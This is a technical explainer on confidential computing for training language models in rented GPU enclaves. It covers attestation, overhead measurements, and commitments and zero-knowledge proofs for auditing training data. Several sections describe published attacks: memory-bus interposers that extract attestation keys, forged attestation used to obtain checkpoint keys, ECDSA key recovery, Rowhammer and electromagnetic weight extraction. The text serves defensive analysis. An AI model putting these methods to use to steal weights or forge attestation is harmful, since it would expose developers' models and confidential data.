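Even the medical model needs more than one GPU to train. At 32 bits, its weights and optimizer state take 156 gigabytes. Training also needs a gradient for each weight, a number showing which way to adjust it. The gradients take another 52 gigabytes, bringing the total to 208 before any intermediate results. A B200, also of the Blackwell generation, has about 183 gigabytes that programs can use.

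GPUs in the same server exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. This data may include gradients and intermediate results computed from the medical text. On eight-GPU Hopper systems, NVIDIA's generally available Protected PCIe mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext for speed. Someone who managed to tap NVLink inside the server could read that traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

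The next generation, Rubin, should extend this further. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as the company's third generation of confidential computing, and VentureBeat reports that it provides encryption across a whole rack, which holds 72 GPUs in Rubin's largest standard configuration. Each Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second over NVLink, twice Blackwell's rate, so there is more traffic to encrypt.

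The design is weakest for large training runs, which use thousands of GPUs spread over many servers. Ordinarily a GPU can exchange data with the network without going through the processor's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this shortcut, so data must go from the GPU to its own virtual machine, then over the network to the other GPU's virtual machine, and finally to that GPU. They did not measure how much slower this is. The medical developer can avoid the problem by staying within one server, but a frontier developer can't.

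### The checkpoint that leaves

Each time the script saves a checkpoint, the GPUs encrypt the weights and optimizer state and send them through the staging buffers, and the virtual machine decrypts them into its private memory. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer speed of about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU. At that speed, 156 gigabytes spread evenly over eight GPUs would take around two seconds to transfer. Writing the file to disk would probably take longer.

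The checkpoint needs its own key because the keys that protect the virtual machine's memory disappear when the machine shuts down. The script encrypts the checkpoint with a key from the developer's server and writes it to the company's disk. To resume from it later, a new virtual machine has to pass attestation again, so the developer can refuse if someone has found a flaw in the chips or the software in the meantime.

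The hardware does not automatically encrypt files written to disk, so the developer's software has to do it. If the developer forgot to encrypt a log file containing sample passages, or a crash report containing part of the memory, the cloud company would receive it in plaintext. Attestation would not detect the mistake, because the enclave would be running exactly the code that the developer approved.

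When the job ends, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

### How much slower training runs

NVIDIA advertises that confidential mode on Blackwell runs at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. Its published figures are for running a finished model, Qwen3.5-397B, on B300 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens produced per second) by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. NVIDIA gives no training figures alongside these.

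Two confidential-computing companies measured training, and both published in June 2026. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, tested full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, trained a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. They report how much longer each training step took. The table converts their results into lost throughput so the two sets can be compared.

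| Measured by | GPUs | Training job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | Same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 (Blackwell) | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, full fine-tuning | 21% |
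| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, LoRA | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, full fine-tuning | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, LoRA | 32% |

At these rates, a Blackwell job that normally takes ten days would take about 11 to 13 days with full training and about 14 with LoRA. The medical model is smaller than any in the table and might slow down more. Confidential mode adds a roughly fixed delay each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. Verma and Drean timed one such launch on a B300 at 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in confidential mode. The delay matters more when each launch involves less arithmetic, which is also how they explain LoRA's larger slowdown.

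The two teams disagree somewhat about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean's Hopper results make that hard to accept, because full fine-tuning lost 18 per cent of its speed even though Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Verma and Drean also found that small exchanges between GPUs took about 10 microseconds longer on both generations. Most of that delay seems to come from setting up each exchange in confidential mode, but only NVIDIA can see exactly why.

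These figures are imprecise, because Verma and Drean ran each training job once per mode, took the median over 80 to 100 steps in most cases, and used different models, software and chips from each other. Still, both work for firms that would benefit from low numbers, and both measured slowdowns well above the 2 per cent NVIDIA advertises. The medical developer could probably accept a fifth more computing time. On a $78 million run, the reported cost of training GPT-4, losing a fifth of throughput would add nearly $20 million, assuming the slowdown gets no worse across thousands of GPUs, which neither team tested.

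### What the auditor learns from a measurement

These protections hide the developer's secrets from the cloud company. The auditor gets an attestation containing a measurement, which on AMD's chips is a 48-byte hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code, and changing one character of the code changes the hash completely. Asad and colleagues write in their primer that a measurement is "identity, not behavior". If the developer loaded a program that trains on stolen data, the chip would still sign a valid report about it.

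To learn anything from the hash, the auditor has to know which program produces it and what that program does. The developer can hand over the source code for the auditor to read, build and hash. The build has to produce identical files every time, which takes some care. The measurement of the starting image doesn't cover the training script, which arrives later in encrypted form, so the loader has to hash the script and put the result in a field of the attestation that software can fill in.

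Handing over the code shows the auditor the training recipe. This may not bother the medical developer much, since fine-tuning a public model is fairly standard, but a frontier developer may value its recipe as much as its weights.

Such a developer could keep part of the recipe secret by splitting it into code and settings. The auditor would read a general-purpose training program that accepts only text whose hashes appear on a list signed by the licensor. The learning rate, the order of the data and the number of passes would be in an encrypted settings file that the auditor never sees. The auditor would still have to check that no setting could bypass this rule, for instance by naming a second folder of data. A developer whose advantage is an unusual training method couldn't hide the method this way, because it would be in the code the auditor reads.

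A better solution is to attest a short, public checking program to the auditor instead of the training code. Training runs in one enclave, and only the developer checks that enclave's measurement. The checking program runs in another. It takes the licensed text, the checkpoints, the settings and the training log as secret inputs, and outputs a verdict and a commitment to the final weights. The auditor reads the checking program, computes its hash and looks for that hash in the attestation, without seeing the training code. Jin and colleagues' block-by-block recomputation uses much the same idea.

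To check the medical claim, the program would compare the text with the licensor's signed list. It would then repeat the logged steps from some of the checkpoints and see whether it reached the next checkpoint each time, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. It would also confirm that the chain of checkpoints leads from the public starting model to the committed weights.

A program that does all this is no longer very short. To repeat training steps, it needs a GPU, NVIDIA's driver and its CUDA software, parts of which are closed. The auditor can identify those parts by their hashes but can't read them. The program also has to contain the developer's training method, or some general way of describing it, which is again a problem if the method is secret. A program that only compared hashes might be short enough to read in an afternoon. It would show that the log lists only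 licensed text, but not that the training followed the log.

The verdict reveals at most one bit per run if the program outputs only yes or no. An auditor who could choose the inputs and repeat the check thousands of times would learn more, so the developer should limit the number of runs. Where the checking program runs also matters, because an auditor who runs it on their own machines becomes the operator, with physical access to a chip that has the weights in its memory.

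## What still leaks from an enclave

Besides controlling the hypervisor, the cloud company in the running example can open the server, replace its firmware, time every transfer to the GPU, and admit people who could hold an antenna near the rack. Researchers have tried all these kinds of access on comparable machines or chips. They opened a server and obtained keys that the company could use, indirectly, to get the medical weights and text, but they learned little more from timing the GPU's traffic than when the chip was busy.

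### Reading the memory bus

The processor and its memory modules exchange data over a set of wires called the memory bus. Someone with brief access to an open server can insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot, and connect it to an instrument that records everything that passes. The recording contains only ciphertext, but server chips encrypt deterministically, so writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext both times.

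A repeated ciphertext shows only that two values are equal, but that can be enough to reveal a value that comes from a short list. If a block of memory always holds one of 16 known values, an attacker who has matched each value to its ciphertext can read the block from then on without the key.

Dictionary attacks work poorly against model weights, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which could in principle take 2^128 different values, far too many to list. Text is a little easier to guess, since every article from one publisher may open with the same words. Still, a block of four tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10^18 values.

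Digital signatures are a much better target. In ECDSA, a very common signature scheme, the signer picks a fresh secret number k for each signature and publishes two numbers, r and s. The first comes from multiplying a fixed public point on an elliptic curve by k. The second is

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows r, s and h. Anyone who also learns k can solve for the private key:

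d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

Programs multiply by k quickly by cutting it into short chunks and using each chunk to look up an entry in a small table. With 4-bit chunks, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The attacker compares the ciphertext of each looked-up entry with a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries, and every match reveals 4 bits of k. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this method to extract an Intel attestation key from a single signature.

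*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack on SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The attack tapped the memory bus to record the addresses a program visited, which the processor doesn't encrypt. These addresses can reveal secrets when a program looks things up. For example, a tokenizer, which turns words into tokens, visits different places in its table for different words, so the medical developer would be safer tokenizing the text in its own office.

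Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, so companies that relied on enclaves could argue that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory. Three attacks published in September and October 2025 made that argument hard to defend.

| Attack | Equipment | Machines affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory, running SGX | An attestation signing key |
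| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation signing key, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

WireTap's interposer reads memory traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built it from second-hand electronics. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says they got the key in less than 45 minutes. They used it to forge reports that Intel's own checking software accepted. They tried the forgeries on four blockchain networks, including the test network of Secret Network, which runs its contracts inside enclaves. Secret Network's test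 network accepted their fake machine and sent it a secret seed.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with memory signals. Its interposer makes several addresses refer to the same physical memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as harmless. AMD's table of page ownership does not prevent this, because it records who owns each address, while the interposer changes which physical memory the address refers to.

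TEE.fail extends WireTap's method to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues made the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon servers and AMD's Zen 5 servers. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't prevent the attack on Zen 5, because it hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from an interposer reading the wires. On the AMD machine, they took keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. OpenSSL's signing code is constant-time, which means that its running time and the addresses it visits don't depend on the secret, but the values it writes still do.

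The attack has practical obstacles. The interposer monitors one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to run an enclave, so Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system to put the data they wanted on the module they were watching. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) lists control of the operating system as a second requirement, alongside access to the hardware. This requirement would stop a visitor who had only physical access, but the cloud company controls the operating system of every server it owns.

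The enclaves had memory encryption on in all three attacks, and Intel's service rated the machine in TEE.fail as fully up to date. None of the three teams tried to recover a model's weights or training text.

### How a stolen attestation key unlocks the weights

The main danger to the medical model is in the key-release exchange. Suppose the cloud company has extracted an attestation key from one of its servers.

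1. The company asks the developer's server for the key to the checkpoint, and the server replies with a fresh challenge.
2. The company writes a report containing the challenge, the measurement of the developer's approved image, and a public key whose private half it holds. It knows the measurement because its own software loads the image.
3. It signs the report with the stolen key.
4. The server finds a valid signature, an approved measurement and no revoked certificate. It encrypts the key to the weights for the company's public key and sends it.

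The company can now decrypt the checkpoint, which was already on its disks. If the same request covers all three files, it also gets the medical text and the training script. It does this without reading weights off the memory bus or breaking the files' encryption.

The company doesn't need to touch the machine that runs the developer's job. Chuang and colleagues could use their stolen key to sign forged reports on any processor, so the company can extract a key from one server on a workbench, taking as long as it likes. The fresh key pair in the exchange doesn't help either, because a company that can forge the report chooses which public key goes in it.

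TEE.fail also got past the GPU's separate attestation, which should be a second obstacle. Chuang and colleagues tested the attack on dstack, Phala's kit for running programs inside Intel's confidential virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own, then ran GPU work with no protection while every check passed. Gu and colleagues explain that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU, and also has full authority to configure the GPU. The GPU's protections are therefore useless if the virtual machine is fake.

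Better protection for attestation keys would not stop every leak. On the Secret network, Chuang and colleagues extracted a node's own private key from its enclave, without using the attestation key. That private key gave them the master key that all of the network's machines share. The medical developer's virtual machine also creates a private key, which it uses to receive the key to the weights. In principle, a company that learned this private key by watching the bus could read the server's reply without forging anything, although nobody has shown this for an AI training job.

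### Attacks through software alone

An attack that forges attestations without opening a server is more worrying, because a remote hacker who takes over the cloud company's systems could use it too. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this on AMD's Milan server chips, the third generation of EPYC and the first to support SEV-SNP, AMD's current form of confidential virtual machine.

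AMD had designed the chip's signing keys to survive a break-in. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and the signing key depends on both the seed and the version of the firmware. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v is

S(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

where H is a hash function that nobody can run backwards. A newer version's secret takes fewer hashes. An attacker who breaks into version 3 gets S(3) and can hash it again to get S(2), but can't go up to S(4). The developer's server can therefore insist on the latest firmware and ignore machines that run an old, broken version. The scheme depends entirely on the root seed, which yields S(v) for every version.

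Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The root seed is held in fuses, tiny components that manufacturers burn to store permanent values. Shen and Qin found that AMD had protected these fuses against reading, but not properly against writing, and they worked out the seed in two ways by writing to them. They installed their firmware through the motherboard's remote-management controller, without touching the processor. Other researchers had already extracted seeds from chips up to this generation by disturbing the supply voltage, but that generally requires opening the case.

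With the seed, an operator can sign a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't yet released. The attack doesn't expose weights or data directly, but it lets the operator reach them through key release, as a stolen Intel key does. AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is weak because AMD can't replace the flawed code, which is in the chip's permanent memory, and the attack defeats the version check that was supposed to expose old firmware. The sensible response for the medical developer is to refuse all Milan chips in its key-release policy.

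Shen and Qin also list attacks from the hypervisor. Some exploit faults in the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level software, and others exploit mistakes in how the chip sets up its ownership table. AMD has responded with updates that raise the version number, so a developer can block these attacks by requiring the new version. An attack that Takekoshi and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 is harder to block this way. The host gives each virtual machine tables describing its hardware, and the starting measurement doesn't cover them. A malicious host can use those tables to run its own code inside the virtual machine's kernel, and the attestation would still show the approved measurement. One defence is to divide the virtual machine into privilege levels so that such code can't reach the rest.

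On AMD chips without ciphertext hiding, a hypervisor can also watch for the repeating patterns that an interposer records. HyperTheft extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels in 2024, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. CipherSteal, a 2025 attack cited by Shen and Qin, used them to steal the input data of neural networks running inside enclaves. Ciphertext side channels exist only where memory encryption is on, so both attacks succeeded with the protection active. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument that weights have too many possible values for a dictionary.

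The medical model has limited exposure to this kind of attack because, during training, its weights pass through the virtual machine's memory only when the script loads or saves a checkpoint. The training text spends more time there, so the developer should require ciphertext hiding.

Another customer might attack the weights while they are on the GPU. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. By flipping a bit in the table that controls which memory each program may use, they gained access to everything on the GPU, including the weights of another user's language model. They then used the GPU to take control of the whole computer.

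They did this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card without a confidential mode, with error correction turned off. They found two cloud providers that rented such cards with error correction off by default. The attack as published fails when error correction is on, and Lin and colleagues say its effect in confidential mode is unknown. NVIDIA has warned that its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be vulnerable to Rowhammer, but nobody has demonstrated it on the type of memory those data-centre GPUs use. The medical developer rents whole GPUs and runs only its own code on them, so this attacker could not start the attack.

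### What the GPU's traffic gives away

Gu and colleagues studied what the host can learn without breaking the enclave's protections. They ran a single H100 in confidential mode, attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, and instrumented NVIDIA's open-source driver to see what passed through the unprotected staging memory. They identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

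| Route | What it carries | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Instructions from the driver, and replies | Message headers, which show the number, order and progress of messages |
| Small transfers through the management processor | Up to 4,096 bytes at a time in their tests | How long each transfer takes, which gives a rough idea of its size |
| Memory faults | Reports of program errors | A counter that moves whenever the GPU logs an error |
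| Unified memory | Data that the processor and GPU share automatically | Some queue positions and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that wipe memory after use | The commands themselves, and their completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's computing software | The user's data, weights and programs | Unknown |

The contents of the driver's commands were encrypted, but the headers were not, and Gu and colleagues could find every message in the queue by following a plaintext list of 129 memory addresses. They also worked out the codes for 1,588 types of command and used them to label the traffic they intercepted inside the virtual machine. The host can't intercept traffic there, so it can see that a command was sent but not which type.

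The timing test covered all 4,394 transfers through the management processor over the life of a virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of sending a command took up most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took considerably longer. An observer could therefore tell a large transfer from a small one, but couldn't determine the exact size of either.

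None of this gave them weights, text or the model's architecture. Confidential mode protects models better than ordinary GPUs do, since earlier researchers had reconstructed whole models by monitoring the traffic between the processor and an unprotected GPU. One of those attacks, published in 2021, reportedly produced copies as accurate as the original.

The last row of the table matters most to the medical developer, because its weights and text travel by the CUDA route. NVIDIA keeps that software closed, so Gu and colleagues could only infer what it does. They expect that the copy engine encrypts large transfers, as NVIDIA describes. They saw the software fetch the relevant encryption keys, which is consistent with that description, but they couldn't follow the data itself. The evidence that the most valuable traffic is secret therefore comes largely from NVIDIA, which sells the product.

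Encryption also leaves the length of a message visible, and the cloud company can learn more from this than from the headers. If it knows that checkpoints usually take 12 bytes per weight, it can work out from the developer's 156-gigabyte file that the model has 13 billion weights. Few public models have that many, so it can make a good guess at the family the developer started from. It can also estimate the number of training tokens from the size of the text file, and the pace of the run from the timing of batches and checkpoints.

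This leak is mostly harmless for the medical developer because the starting model is public. A company training a new frontier model would reveal the model's size to its operator. It could pad its files with random data before encrypting them, though this would take more storage. Gu and colleagues recommend similar measures for the GPU's traffic, which are to encrypt the headers and either make every transfer take the same time or add random delays.

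### Radio emission from the chip

A chip has to decrypt the weights to multiply with them, and the multiplication gives off weak radio waves that depend on the numbers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) measured these waves on two NVIDIA GPUs, neither of which has a confidential mode. Memory encryption would not have prevented the leak, because it does not protect the weights during the multiplication.

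An attacker can use correlation power analysis to recover a weight. The attacker feeds the model known inputs and guesses the weight's value. From that guess, the attacker predicts which bits inside the chip will change for each input, and so how strong the chip's emission should be. The attacker repeats this for every possible value and keeps the one whose predictions best match the measurements.

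They first placed a probe directly above the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer (32 filters of 3 × 3 weights) of a tiny image-recognition network. Each weight took 100,000 to 300,000 measurements with their basic method, and combining several readings for the same weight cut this to about 10,000 in their best example. To keep the number of guesses manageable, they set some inputs to zero, which an attacker can't do with a language model.

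In a second experiment, an antenna placed 100 centimetres away behind a pane of glass recorded an RTX 4090 gaming card running Llama 3.2, a language model with about 1 billion weights. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight and tried to find the eighth. They did this for one group in each of three matrices. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 plausible values for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They call the result a proof of concept, with no practical use yet.

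Stealing a whole model this way is far from practical, because without the seven known neighbours each weight would take up to about 2^44 (18 trillion) guesses. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief may not need every weight. When a developer fine-tunes a public model with LoRA, only the small set of added weights is secret. Training is probably a harder target than running a finished model, though nobody has tested this. The method needs many recordings of the same weights, and training changes them at every step.

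Cruder information leaks more easily. The recordings from the gaming card clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated and that larger batches took longer. Earlier work that Horvath and colleagues cite recovered the architecture of image-recognition networks from a distance. A metal enclosure would protect a developer against someone outside the server room, but not against the cloud company, which can put its probe inside the enclosure.

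### When the operator owns the building

The chip makers say they never promised to stop the interposer attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel stated that the research did not change its earlier position, which was the same as AMD's. NVIDIA's list of exclusions shows that it takes a similar position.

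There is a reasonable engineering case for deterministic encryption. Intel's older enclaves for desktop computers used encryption that varied with every write, which hid repeated values. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel dropped those enclaves partly because they were slow. Chuang and colleagues explain that the change to deterministic encryption was meant to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The medical developer's checkpoint is about 300 times the older limit, so a customer who wanted to train a language model would not have bought the safer design.

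The exclusion also makes sense for many of the people an enclave has to keep out. A hacker who breaks in from abroad, another customer whose virtual machine shares the server, and an administrator who works from another city all lack physical access to the machine, so they cannot carry out the bus attacks.

The cloud company, which enclaves are supposed to exclude, is different because it owns the building and employs the technicians. It can take a server out of service for an afternoon without telling anyone, and it already controls the operating system that the attack needs to modify. KU Leuven's researchers say that Battering RAM leaves no trace and that an attacker could reach the motherboard through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. A state that can order a cloud company to open its data centre could also order it to fit an interposer.

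Current server chips can't make a cloud company technically unable to read a hospital's or licensor's records if the company is willing to attack its own machines. The vendors' position is close to an admission of this. In their poster presenting TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues write that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud".

An enclave still makes the weights harder for a cloud company to steal. Without an enclave, an employee can copy them with an ordinary administrator's command, perhaps while fixing something else. To take them from an enclave, somebody has to order parts, open a server, extract a key and use it to get past the checks on the developer's key server. That takes a deliberate plan, probably involving several people, and a large cloud company would lose many customers if it came out. This is more reassuring when the operator has thousands of customers to lose than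 when it is a small firm in a country whose government makes the decisions.

### Tying the keys to known machines

A proper fix would require new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Most proposals therefore keep the existing encryption and change which machines the developer's key server trusts.

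An ordinary attestation does not show where the chip is. This matters a great deal on the blockchain networks that the 2025 attacks targeted, because anyone may join them with a machine at home. WireTap's discoverers recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. After TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues, several of them began to check that a machine is in a known, secure data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops this idea for confidential virtual machines under the name "data center execution assurance". *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse machines in a form that works across different makers' enclaves.

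In a stricter version, the developer's server keeps a list of individual processors and releases the decryption key only to chips that somebody has registered as being in a safe place. AMD's chips already carry a unique identifier, which a customer uses to fetch the right certificate. An attacker who steals a key from an unregistered chip on a workbench can't use it to get the decryption key, and has to get at one of the registered machines instead.

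These measures work well against outsiders but do much less against the cloud company. Proving that a server is in the company's data centre doesn't protect it from the company, which can open any machine there. A list of processors at least forces the company to attack the particular machines the developer rents, instead of any spare server. The developer can make that harder by releasing keys only when it has started a job itself, and by using a new key for every job so that one successful forgery doesn't open every old checkpoint. It can also check whether a server went offline for an hour before requesting the weights, although a company that plans ahead can tamper with the machine before registering it.

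The remaining step is to take the machines out of the operator's sole control, for example by locking them in a cage whose key a third party holds and adding seals that show whether anyone has opened a server. Someone the developer trusts then has to inspect each machine before it goes on the list and keep watching it afterwards.

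## How commitments and zero-knowledge proofs hide weights and data from the verifier

The medical developer still has to convince the auditor without showing it the licensed text or the weights. The developer sends only commitments, which are short strings, and a zero-knowledge proof. The text and weights stay hidden if the auditor can learn nothing about them from what it receives.

### Hiding and binding

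A commitment scheme is a function that takes a message m and a random number r and returns a string, C = Commit(m; r). The developer publishes C at the start. To open the commitment later, it reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute C. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of hiding and binding as games against an attacker with realistic computing power.

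In the hiding game, the attacker chooses two messages. A referee tosses a coin, commits to one of the messages with fresh randomness, and gives the attacker C. The scheme is hiding if

|Pr[the attacker guesses the right message] − 1/2|

is negligible, meaning so close to zero that no realistic attacker could profit from it. Letting the attacker choose the messages makes this a demanding test. It covers an auditor who already knows that a patient's record contains one of two diagnoses and only wants to learn which.

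In the binding game, the attacker looks for two different messages m and m′, with randomness r and r′, for which Commit(m; r) = Commit(m′; r′). The scheme is binding if the attacker's chance of finding them is negligible.

The Pedersen commitment has both properties. It needs a public modulus and two public numbers, g and h, and in its simplest form

C = g^m × h^r

Take the modulus 23, with g = 4 and h = 9. The powers of 4 run through 11 different values modulo 23 before they repeat, as do the powers of 9, so m and r can each be anything from 0 to 10. To commit to the value 3 with randomness 5, the developer computes 4³ = 18 and 9⁵ = 8 (both modulo 23), and 18 × 8 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23. The value 7 with randomness 10 gives 8 × 18, which is also 6. An auditor who receives a 6 can't tell whether the developer committed to 3 or 7, or indeed to any other value, because each has exactly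 one random number that produces 6:

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness that gives 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

If the developer picks its random number from the 11 possibilities with equal probability, the commitment is equally likely to be 6 whatever the value is. The 6 therefore contains no information about the value, so more computing power would not help the auditor.

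With numbers this small, binding fails. A developer who committed to 3 could later claim to have committed to 7. To find the second pair, it only has to work out that 9 = 4⁸ modulo 23. Conversely, anyone who has both pairs can calculate that exponent as (3 − 7)/(10 − 5) = 8 modulo 11. Cheating is therefore exactly as hard as finding the exponent, which is known as the discrete logarithm problem. Real systems use groups with around 2^255 elements, where nobody knows a practical way to solve this problem. The developer must not choose h itself, because it could choose a power of g whose exponent it knows.

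A quantum computer that could solve the discrete logarithm problem would let developers lie about their old Pedersen commitments, but it wouldn't let anyone read them. This lasting secrecy suits medical records, which may stay sensitive for decades.

### Why a hash needs salt

If a developer sends a plain hash of each record, an attacker can win the hiding game every time by hashing both messages and seeing which result matches. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but this attack doesn't require it. The same attack works on any scheme that always gives the same string for the same message.

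The attack works whenever the auditor can list the possibilities. If each record contains a nine-digit patient number and a yes-or-no diagnosis, there are two billion possible records. A good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so the auditor could recover every record in the dataset almost immediately. A journal article is much harder to guess, but an auditor with its own copy can hash it and see whether the developer used it.

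The developer can prevent this by joining a long random string, called a salt (ρ), to each record m before hashing it, so that C = H(m‖ρ). An auditor who guesses the record correctly can't confirm the guess without also guessing the salt, and a 256-bit salt has 2^256 possible values. Each record needs its own salt, because opening a record for inspection reveals its salt, and if all the records shared one, the auditor could then test guesses about the rest. In a zero-knowledge proof, the salts are part of the witness, so the auditor never sees them.

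### Committing to a weight matrix

A hash treats a file as a whole, but training does arithmetic on the individual numbers in it. Proof systems therefore usually commit to weights in a form that lets the developer prove facts about them later.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, an early proof system for training neural networks, first turn every value into a whole number by multiplying it by 2^16 and rounding, so a weight of 0.0137 becomes 898. They then treat each matrix as a polynomial. A matrix with 2 and 5 in its top row and 1 and 3 in its bottom row becomes

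W(x, y) = 2(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1x(1 − y) + 3xy = 2 − x + 3y − xy

where x is the row and y the column, both counted from 0. Putting in zeros and ones gives back the weights, so W(0, 1) = 5. The polynomial also has values at other points, such as W(4, 7) = −9, and these generally depend on all four weights at once. If the developer swapped in a different matrix, it would get a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points. Checking one random point therefore almost certainly exposes the swap, provided there are enough points to choose from. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime of roughly 2^254. A matrix with 2^n entries needs n variables, so 34 are enough for 13 billion weights.

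To commit to the polynomial, the developer gives each weight its own public number:

C = h^r × g₁^w₁ × g₂^w₂ × g₃^w₃ × …

A single random number r hides the whole list. The developer can later prove that the committed polynomial equals −9 at (4, 7) without revealing the four weights. *zkDL* uses a variant called Hyrax, which arranges the weights in a square and commits to each row. For 13 billion weights, this produces about 114,000 strings instead of one. In return, the auditor's work for each check grows only with the square root of the number of weights.

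### Linking the data to the final weights

For each training step, the developer commits to the batch of data, the weights before the step, the gradients and the weights after it. The proof then has to show that these fit together. For one layer of a simple network, the main equations are:

- Z = A·W, in which the layer multiplies its input A by its weights W
- G = Aᵀ·E, which gives the gradient from the input and the error E passed back from later layers
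- W′ = W − ηG, which gives the new weights, where η is the learning rate

Pedersen commitments make the last equation easy to check, because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. In the small example, the commitment to a weight of 3 with randomness 5 is 6, and the commitment to an update of 2 with randomness 4 is 4. Their product is 24, or 1 modulo 23. Committing to the new weight, 5, with randomness 5 + 4 = 9 also gives 1. The auditor can confirm the addition by multiplying the first two commitments and comparing the result with the third, without knowing any of the weights.

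Some operations in a language model do not reduce to adding and multiplying. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves LoRA fine-tuning of a language model was done correctly and handles these operations with lookup tables. A public table lists valid pairs of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table without showing which ones. For softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the system splits each input into five digits and looks up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries.

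The steps form a chain because the commitment to the weights after one step is also the commitment to the weights before the next. The chain starts with the public model that the medical developer downloaded. Because that model is public, the developer can open the first commitment, and the auditor can check it against its own copy of that model. The last commitment, to the finished weights, stays closed. If the proof covers every step and every batch comes from the committed text, no undeclared data can have changed the weights. This is the strict claim that the medical developer has to prove, although the licensor still has to vouch that the committed text is the right one.

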